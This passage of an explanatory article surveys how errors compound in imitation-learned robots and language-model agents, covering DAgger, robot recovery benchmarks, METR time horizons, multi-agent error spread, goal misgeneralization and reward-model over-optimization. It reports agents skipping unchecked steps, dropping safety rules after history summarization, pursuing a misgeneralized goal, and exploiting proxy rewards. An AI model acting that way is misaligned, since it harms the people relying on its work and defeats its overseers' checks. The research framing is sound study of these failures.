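Suppose a task lasts T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on course. After its first mistake, it never gets back. To make that first mistake at step t, it has to get through t − 1 steps without one, which gives a probability of ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). It then spends the remaining T − t + 1 steps off course. Adding up all the possible steps gives the average time off course:

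Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

Every factor of (1 − ε) is below 1, so the total is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1). That equals εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε. A policy that corrects each mistake at once spends only Tε steps off course. With a mistake in one step out of 10,000, the averages are:

| Steps in the task | Steps off course if it never recovers | If it recovers in 10 steps | If it recovers at once |
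|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 10 | 1 |

The average of 48 steps off course combines two very different outcomes. About 90% of the 1,000-step runs contain no mistake, and the others spend an average of 509 steps off course. If every step off course does harm, a mistake the policy never recovers from is a runaway failure unless something limits the length of the task.

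### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to fill the gap in the recordings. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, while a computer records the situations it gets into.
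3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action the expert would have taken.
4. A new policy learns from all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

In the driving example, the second round would include situations near the edge of the lane, labeled "steer left". The expert can also drive part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

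A policy trained with DAgger does worse than the expert by at most about uTε. Here T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows in proportion to the task's length. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. For the 1,000-step task, the bound is half a step at u = 5 and 100 steps at u = 1,000.

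DAgger can therefore teach a policy to steer back from the edge of a lane, but not to recover after driving off a cliff. It also requires running a flawed policy and letting it make mistakes, which is easy in the racing game Ross and colleagues tested it on but dangerous on a public road. The number of rounds their proof requires also grows with the length of the task.

### Two results that seem to conflict

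Ross and Bagnell's original example of loss that grows with the square of a task's length used a policy that errs at a fixed rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would solve that example perfectly after a single demonstration. But they also proved that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid quadratic growth in every task. For any method given N demonstrations, there is a task with S possible situations and T steps on which the expected loss is at least ST²/N, up to a constant factor.

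The result holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do during N attempts, as DAgger does. Some situations never come up in those attempts, so the learner has to guess, and in the worst case a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because u is then as large as the task length T. A learner that knows in advance how each action changes the situation can do better, with a loss that grows as T to the power 1.5.

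*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that length need not matter at all in some settings. It analyzes behavior cloning with the log loss, a penalty that rises as the model gives a lower probability to the expert's action. The log loss summed over a demonstration measures how likely the model is to reproduce all of it.

The two results rest on different assumptions. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, a run that goes wrong can lose reward at every remaining step, so the possible loss grows with the length of the task. The right action in a given situation can also change from one step to the next, so longer tasks contain more to learn. Foster and colleagues get a result that doesn't depend on length when the total possible loss is fixed, a single rule applies throughout, and the set of policies the learner can choose from includes the expert's.

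Suppose a policy gets through 99% of its 1,000-step runs without a mistake, and the task then doubles in length while the number of demonstrations stays the same:

| Assumptions | Effect on the average loss |
|---|---|
| One rule throughout, and a failed run costs a fixed amount | Unchanged |
| One rule throughout, and every step off course costs something | Doubles |
| A separate rule for each step, and every step off course costs something | Quadruples |

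In the first two cases, the longer demonstrations provide twice as much data about the same rule, so the error rate per step can halve and 99% of runs still finish without a mistake. In the third, the extra data covers only the extra steps. None of this helps a policy recover from a mistake. Under Foster and colleagues' result, the first mistake is rare, but a run that contains one can still lose everything at stake.

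### When actions are continuous

These results suit tasks where the learner picks from a list, such as moves in chess or words in a text, because its choice either matches the expert's or doesn't. A learner controlling a robot arm instead chooses quantities such as joint angles, which almost never match the expert's exactly, so its success depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

The feedback arithmetic from the first section applies here, with k as the factor that multiplies a deviation at each step. If a policy adds an error of 0.01 millimeters at every step, the arm is never more than 0.1 millimeters off when k is 0.9, but it is about 1.4 meters off after 100 steps when k is 1.1.

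Engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that stability does not guarantee that k stays below 1. They constructed tasks in which the machine is stable, both by itself and under the expert's control, yet the learner's error in operation is exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations. This holds for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation.

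The policy reacts to what it observes, so a slightly wrong learned reaction can increase a deviation at every step, even though the machine would have settled down without the policy. The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine steady but would destabilize the other, and the learner cannot determine from the demonstrations which machine it has. Sending no commands would be safe for both machines but would not imitate the expert. Any simple policy that copies the expert closely makes one of the two machines unstable.

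Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. Sending no commands, or random ones, at first caused larger errors than the learned policies did. But those errors did not build up, and eventually both approaches did better than every policy learned from the expert.

This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how common such tasks are. Behavior cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, and certain more complex policies avoid it in the tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues built. But if the machine is unstable by itself, like a robot that has to balance, there are tasks where no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can keep its errors from growing exponentially.

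### Two remedies

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two remedies that many robotics teams already used. The first is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the situation again. In a stable system, this interrupts the loop in which the policy reacts badly to its own errors, so deviations die away while the chunk runs. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the task's length.

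In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of predicted actions sharply raised the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but executing only the first action did not. The arm was stable because the policy chose target positions and a separate low-level controller moved the arm to them. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller.

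The second remedy, noise injection, also applies to unstable machines. While the expert performs the task, software adds a small random disturbance to each action before the machine carries it out. It records the action the expert intended, so the data includes the expert's recoveries from being pushed off course. Unlike DAgger, this needs only one round of data collection, and nobody has to run a half-trained policy. On HalfCheetah it performed about as well as DAgger.

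When Zhang and colleagues recorded the disturbed actions instead of the ones the expert intended, the policy learned to imitate the noise, with catastrophic results. They also mixed disturbed demonstrations with clean ones, because a policy that sees only disturbed runs can drift away from the expert's normal path. Their proof assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances and that the machine responds smoothly. Contact between a gripper and an object often isn't smooth, so the guarantee may not hold when a robot grasps something.

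### Robots knocked off course

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually report how often such a policy completes a task from a normal starting position. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests policies from the middle of a task that has already gone wrong. It uses 2,000 such situations collected in two simulators, for example with the gripper holding the wrong object or an object knocked out of place. Each test replays the actions that led to the situation and then lets a policy take over.

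On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, a policy from the robot maker Unitree succeeded in 98.83% of normal runs but only 48.00% of runs that started off course. The best of the six policies at recovering, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 94.17% of normal runs and 64.40% of off-course runs. The policy with the best normal score can therefore be far from the best at recovering. Li and colleagues kept only situations from which four screening policies had recovered in 10% to 90% of attempts, so these figures do not measure how often robots recover from ordinary slips.

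In the other simulator, policies recovered from 15% to 20% of the situations that their own failed runs had produced. The best alternative policy for each group recovered from 58% to 70% of the same situations, so most were recoverable. Some of this gap arises because Li and colleagues picked runs in which the original policy had failed. Even so, the gap suggests that a second copy of the same policy would make a poor backup.

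Going back to an earlier point also helped. When Li and colleagues restarted π0.5 from 30 steps before the trouble, its success rate on LIBERO rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. Adding a separate model that detected trouble and triggered the rewind raised it to 77.0%. A simulator can put every object back where it was, but a real robot can't undo some mistakes, such as spilling a drink.

Other teams have tried to train recovery into the policy. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a simulated test that holds the gripper open for about a second just as the robot tries to grasp something. Policies trained only on successful demonstrations recovered poorly, probably because those demonstrations included no failed grasps. The policies could not have been copying bad actions, since the demonstrations contained none.

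In reinforcement learning, a policy practices a task and learns from its successes and failures, so it encounters the results of its own mistakes. *ExpertGen* (2026) compares imitation and reinforcement learning on three tasks while random forces push the robot's hand. The imitation-trained policy's success rate fell by about 47 percentage points on average, and to 1.9% on one task. The version with reinforcement learning lost 28.6 points. However, it had practiced under such disturbances, which may explain the difference more than the learning method does.

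*RL-100* (2025) reports a test on real robots trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. People pushed the robots, tugged at towels they were folding and dragged objects they were moving, and the policies still completed 96% of the tasks on average. *Recova* (2026) automates a version of DAgger on four real robot stations, where control passes between the normal policy, a recovery policy and a person. Over four rounds of collecting data and retraining, the success rate rose and people had to intervene less often.

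Recovery can also come from software added around an unchanged policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, tested this on a real robot arm running π0.5, which completed 19 or 20 of every 20 undisturbed runs. They then disrupted 100 runs. In 60 of them they changed the instruction partway through, and in the other 40 they either jolted the arm or moved all the objects. Their recovery procedure has four steps:

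1. Software monitors the policy's internal activity and interrupts it when that activity looks unlike the activity in successful runs.
2. It finds a recent moment when the run was still going well, and uses artificial camera images to predict what the policy would do from there.
3. It picks a point on that predicted path just before the arm would touch anything.
4. It puts back any objects that matter, moves the arm to that point, and returns control to the policy.

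| Disruption | Successes without the procedure | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | 8 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Physical disturbance | 13 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The procedure has to account for action chunking, in which a robot carries out a series of actions and cannot react to anything new until the series ends. In simulations with a policy that carries out 30 actions at a time, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had the arm resume at least 15 centimeters from any movable object.

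A success rate does not distinguish a robot that stops harmlessly from one that smashes a plate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also counted the runs on the real arm that ended in a collision or an operator's emergency stop. There were 21 in the 100 runs without the procedure and 5 with it. The procedure made these dangerous endings rarer, but it didn't limit how hard the arm could hit something when recovery failed.

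## Do language-model agents compound their errors over long tasks?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns largely by imitating human writing. When the model works as an agent, its earlier output and the results of its tool calls become part of the input for each new step. An early mistake, such as a misread number, can therefore cause errors in every later step, much as one steering mistake can take a car trained by imitation into situations missing from its training recordings.

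### The simplest model

Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs an error. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and solving for t gives ln(s)/ln(p), the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
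|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar reasoning in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed, since every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial in a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

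The formula assumes that agents never repair errors, which is too pessimistic even for a weak model. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) recorded Qwen3-8B, a small open model, doing multi-step tasks with software tools, and had a stronger model mark its mistakes. Qwen3-8B made errors in 19% of its steps and later recovered from 19% of those errors. It corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors.

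An agent that repairs a share r of its errors can complete tasks about 1/(1 − r) times as long. Qwen3-8B's repairs would let it complete tasks about a quarter longer. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors would last about 693 steps, the same as an agent that gets 99.9% right and repairs nothing.

The formula also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on simulated housework tasks with an average of nine goals each. The best system, built on GPT-5, met 59% of the goal conditions and finished 16% of the tasks completely. If it had an independent 59% chance of meeting each of nine goals, it would have finished fewer than 1% of the tasks. Its successes must have clustered in certain tasks or runs. Some tasks may have been easier, or one failure may have made the next more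 likely. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the errors while keeping the task the same.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues ran that experiment with a simple task that only its length could make hard. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word and has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The instructions supply all the knowledge and the whole plan, so a failure can only come from errors in carrying out the plan.

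The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A single mistake therefore counted as an error only on the turn where it occurred.

They tested seven models from two families without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, and the turn-by-turn scores confirmed that accuracy dropped as the runs went on.

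One possible cause was the growing length of the text the model had to read. Another was that this text contained the model's own mistakes. To tell them apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and chose how many of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100:

- With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters, almost entirely avoided this loss.
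- With more planted errors in the history, accuracy fell further. This happened to the very large models too.

Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a user gives a model a few correct examples to follow.

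Models trained to reason at length before answering showed little self-conditioning. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have helped, because it rewards a model for getting the answer right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. In models without this reasoning training, deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, but neither asking them to check their own answers nor asking them to reason step by step fully solved the problem.

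The researchers also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one go with at least 80% success. The results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced every model in the table. The last column applies the p^t formula to the step counts.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
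| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could not manage more than six steps.

Self-conditioning is positive feedback, but it runs away only if each error causes at least one more on average. The experiment did not measure how many further errors each error causes, and it covered only errors in the transcript. An agent that reasons afresh at every step can ignore a wrong sum it wrote earlier, but it cannot restore a deleted file this way.

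### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their length in human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate.

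Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model with a constant hazard rate fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. A constant hazard rate means that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of human working time is the same however far it has got. Its 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks would complete 25% of two-day tasks.

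Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which under a constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the group might have mixed people of very different ability.

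In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rise or fall during a task, and for every model it fell. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that the change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a horizon of ten hours, using a typical value from the new analysis for how quickly the hazard falls:

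| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

On a 20-hour task, the agent with the falling hazard has a 35% chance of success, compared with 25% for the other agent. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-hazard curve, but its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that the horizons for 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

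A falling hazard could mean that agents settle down and correct themselves as they work, which would be good news, but it can also appear simply because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and nine hours on the rest. It completes 71% of one-hour tasks. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, it would complete 3% of ten-hour tasks. Instead it completes 23%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The overall hazard therefore appears to fall with task length, even though it is constant within each task.

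Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of METR's type, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during each task. Running the same task more than once can provide the missing information. Two attempts carry twice the total hazard of one, so if the hazard is constant, the chance that both succeed equals the chance of completing one task twice as long. A single task with the same total hazard as the two attempts is less than twice as long if the hazard rises during a task, and more than twice as long if it falls.

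Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising hazard across all tasks, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured.

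Even a clear result could mean either that errors compound within a task or that long tasks are harder for AI than the time humans take to do them suggests. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. To settle the question, Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths, with errors planted along the way. That would extend Sinha and colleagues' method to realistic work.

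The repeated runs also show that giving a failed task to another copy of the same agent may add little, because the copies tend to fail on the same tasks. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases, a model either succeeded in all its runs of a task or failed in all of them. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

### Longer tasks and worse failures

Agents have quickly become more reliable, according to METR's latest results. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Compounding errors have clearly not kept agents from completing long tasks, contrary to the pessimistic reading of p^t.

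The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Very long tasks are scarce, and METR often has to guess how long tasks would take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changes the trend's doubling time by less than 10%, but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

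A tenfold increase in time horizon is also a bigger improvement at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A longer horizon also doesn't show how bad the remaining failures are. In METR's measure, a run that stops and reports a problem counts the same as one that destroys the project, because neither completes the task. An agent's horizon would grow if all its mild failures disappeared, even if its destructive ones stayed.

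Failures may even become worse as horizons grow, because an undetected error has more time to do damage. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard, takes on tasks exactly as long as its 50% horizon, and carries on after its first error. Whatever its horizon, it fails in half of its runs, and in those runs the first error comes on average 44% of the way through. An agent with a one-hour horizon then does about 33 minutes' worth of further work based on the mistake, while one with a 27-hour horizon does about 15 hours' worth.

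Errors of judgment are harder to catch because no automatic check reveals them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that makes a poor judgment early in a long project may pass every later check and still deliver something useless.

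### Steady decay or sudden collapse

Some long-running agents do well for a long time and then fail. Vending-Bench, a test published in February 2025, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it entered a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model running out of room for text, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

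Those results come from early 2025 and don't show how often current models break down. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro ran the business for a full simulated year on a successor benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, and earned more than other leading models. However, average profit can be high even if a few runs end disastrously.

Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. They describe the likely alternative as outcomes that are either "fine, or catastrophically derailed", depending on a trigger that researchers cannot yet reliably predict. They also cite work that found signs of strain in coding agents before a failure, and other work that found failures clustered at one stage of the task. Neither pattern would appear if every step carried the same independent risk.

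This view fits the evidence from Vending-Bench well, but the case for it as a general rule is weaker. In METR's data, a model usually either succeeds or fails in all its runs of a task, so much of the variation in outcomes is between tasks. In Vending-Bench, the same model on the same task sometimes made a profit and sometimes collapsed. An operator can deal with the first pattern by finding the tasks an agent handles badly and not assigning them. That doesn't help with the second, because earlier successes on a task don't rule out a collapse in the next run. A few test runs can reveal a gradual decline, but they can easily miss an occasional collapse.

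### Recovery when nothing reports an error

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each of the 14 models used the same harness to control a character in the same online survival game for seven hours. The characters had to find food, make equipment, build shelters and fight in dungeons, and the results of their actions lasted the whole session.

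The agents nearly always recovered when the game made a problem obvious. Every agent whose character ran out of food eventually found some and ate it. Every agent that tried to build on an unsuitable site eventually found a valid one. Of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight, all but one later completed an item or won.

They did much worse at steps they could skip without getting an error message. The game's guide explains how to build a 37-piece shelter and, on the same page, how to fit a lock, which takes only two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents finished all 37 pieces, but only three then fitted the lock. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other activities when the counter showed that all the pieces were in place. Agents also tended to neglect preparation. Twelve of the 14 filled at most two of their characters' five equipment slots,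 then went into dungeons without full armor and got stuck on the first or second floor.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents focused during hundreds of repetitive actions, and that the agents overlooked the lock because it had no counter. The ranking of the models comes from a single session and could easily change in another. The difference between reported errors and silent omissions is more convincing because it appears across many agents and several parts of the game.

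A harness could turn some omissions into explicit errors. In the game, it could leave a shelter marked incomplete until the door had a lock. At a software company, it could reject a database change until a recent backup exists. This works only for omissions that someone has anticipated.

Agents can also lose an instruction when software shortens a long history to make room for more text. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that this can remove safety constraints given at the start of a task. A rule such as "never email customers" may not come up for hours, so a summary that keeps only what seems relevant to the current work can omit it. The agent gets no error message when the rule disappears, and may get none when it breaks the rule. A harness that blocks the email tool prevents those emails even if the agent has lost the rule.

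Explicit errors are safe only if the failed attempts do no harm. One agent running MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 building sites rejected before it had placed all its projects. The game checked each site before anything was built, so the failed attempts wasted only time. If each had been a $50 order for the wrong part, the agent would have spent $23,400 before it succeeded. Nothing in its behavior suggests it would have stopped at that point if it had still been failing.

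### Errors that spread between agents

Companies increasingly divide long tasks among several agents, which can check one another's work but can also pass on one another's mistakes. Suppose one agent writes a wrong figure in a shared document that four others read. If each of the four has a 20% chance of using the figure in a way that misleads another four agents, the feedback factor k is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and one mistake becomes an average of five, counting the first. If the chance is 30%, k is 1.2, and the mistakes keep spreading until there are no more agents to mislead or somebody corrects them.

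*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published by researchers at Google and MIT in December 2025, compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. By the paper's measure, teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a central coordinator improved results by about 81%.

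The factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that teams fail 17 times as often, since an agent that fails 10% of the time alone could fail at most ten times as often. The gap between the two kinds of team is the more useful finding, because a coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final result. The experiments used models from 2025, and better models may catch more of one another's mistakes, so the exact factors probably don't apply to current systems.

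Layers of checking can reduce the spread of errors without stopping it. Chen and colleagues describe a medical system that passes cases from nurse-like agents to specialist-like ones as the cases become more complex. Its lower tiers absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors, and removing those tiers reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tested.

Agents assigned different roles may still make the same mistakes. The survey also covers a mathematical analysis of teams where each agent gets only weak evidence about its own role. The agents then fall back on what they learned in general training and take nearly identical actions. A "reviewer" built on the same model as the "author" may therefore accept the errors it is meant to find.

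## Can a learned system be made to fail mildly?

A designer who cannot prevent every mistake in a trained system may still be able to influence which kinds it makes. A photo classifier given an image unlike any in its training could confidently guess a label or decline to answer. Declining is the milder failure if a person can then look at the image.

### Unfamiliar inputs

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across eight image and text datasets, a network's outputs often drift toward one constant answer as inputs become less like the training data. Many researchers had assumed that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. The constant answer is usually close to the best one the network could give without using the input. For a network that estimates age from a photo, it would be roughly the average age in the training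 data, with a wide margin of error.

A network passes its input through a series of layers, which multiply the signal by learned weights and add learned constants. The weights respond strongly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks in the later layers until the constants mostly determine the output.

A network's output tends to drift toward a constant answer as its inputs become less familiar, and a designer can make that answer a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible response to an image. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so abstaining is the best response to an image the network cannot interpret. The network abstained more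 often as noise was added to the images. A standard classifier, trained only to name the right label, almost never abstained, and it did about as well on familiar images but much worse on unfamiliar ones.

Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift. Images altered to fool a network pushed its outputs further from the constant answer. Speckled noise made an age estimator predict higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

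The constant answer also has to be safe wherever the system might give it. A steering network trained on ordinary roads might drift toward its average steering angle, roughly straight ahead, which is dangerous on a bend.

### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

A situation can look familiar but call for a different action. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

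This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward was correct, since it gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for reaching the end. But in training the coin was always at the end, so the agent could earn the full reward by learning either goal.

Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

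More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. A maze agent that had to find cheese was harder to correct, and kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training. In each case, the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, but a developer of a general-purpose agent often won't know this.

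Langosco and colleagues argue that a system that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that loses its skills, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Suppose a warehouse robot should fill customers' orders but has learned to empty the shelves. A robot that had lost its skills might hit a shelf and get stuck, but this one would use its ability to recover from errors to work around every obstacle until the warehouse was empty, and no step would produce an error message. Unskilled systems can still do terrible harm if they control something dangerous, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

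### Over-optimizing a learned reward

A goal can also be slightly wrong from the start. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers they will prefer. Its predictions contain errors, and a language model trained to score highly learns to exploit them, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgments. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

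They measured how far each language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold score closely follows one of two formulas:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β ln d)

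In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and software picks the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger β means errors in the proxy cancel the gains sooner.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain has disappeared at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain has disappeared at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady improvement.

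Neither formula limits how far quality can fall, but best-of-n sampling soon needs too many answers to go much further. Doubling the distance d reached with 1,000 answers would take about 50 billion. But in reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run 2.7 times as long as the one that reached the peak would lose all its gains, if the formula holds that far. The decline continues until someone stops the training, and knowing when to stop requires a measure of quality other than the proxy.

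Larger proxies and more comparison data improved gold scores. Larger language models gained less from optimization, but their scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing that distance worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits those methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

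*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often takes the proxy as given, without examining how far a certain amount of preference data allows a model to move. It analyzes the distance and the data mathematically as separate budgets, with the eventual goal of developing accurate scaling laws. The measured curves come from much older models and do not show where the peak is for a current model.

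### From balancing to maximizing

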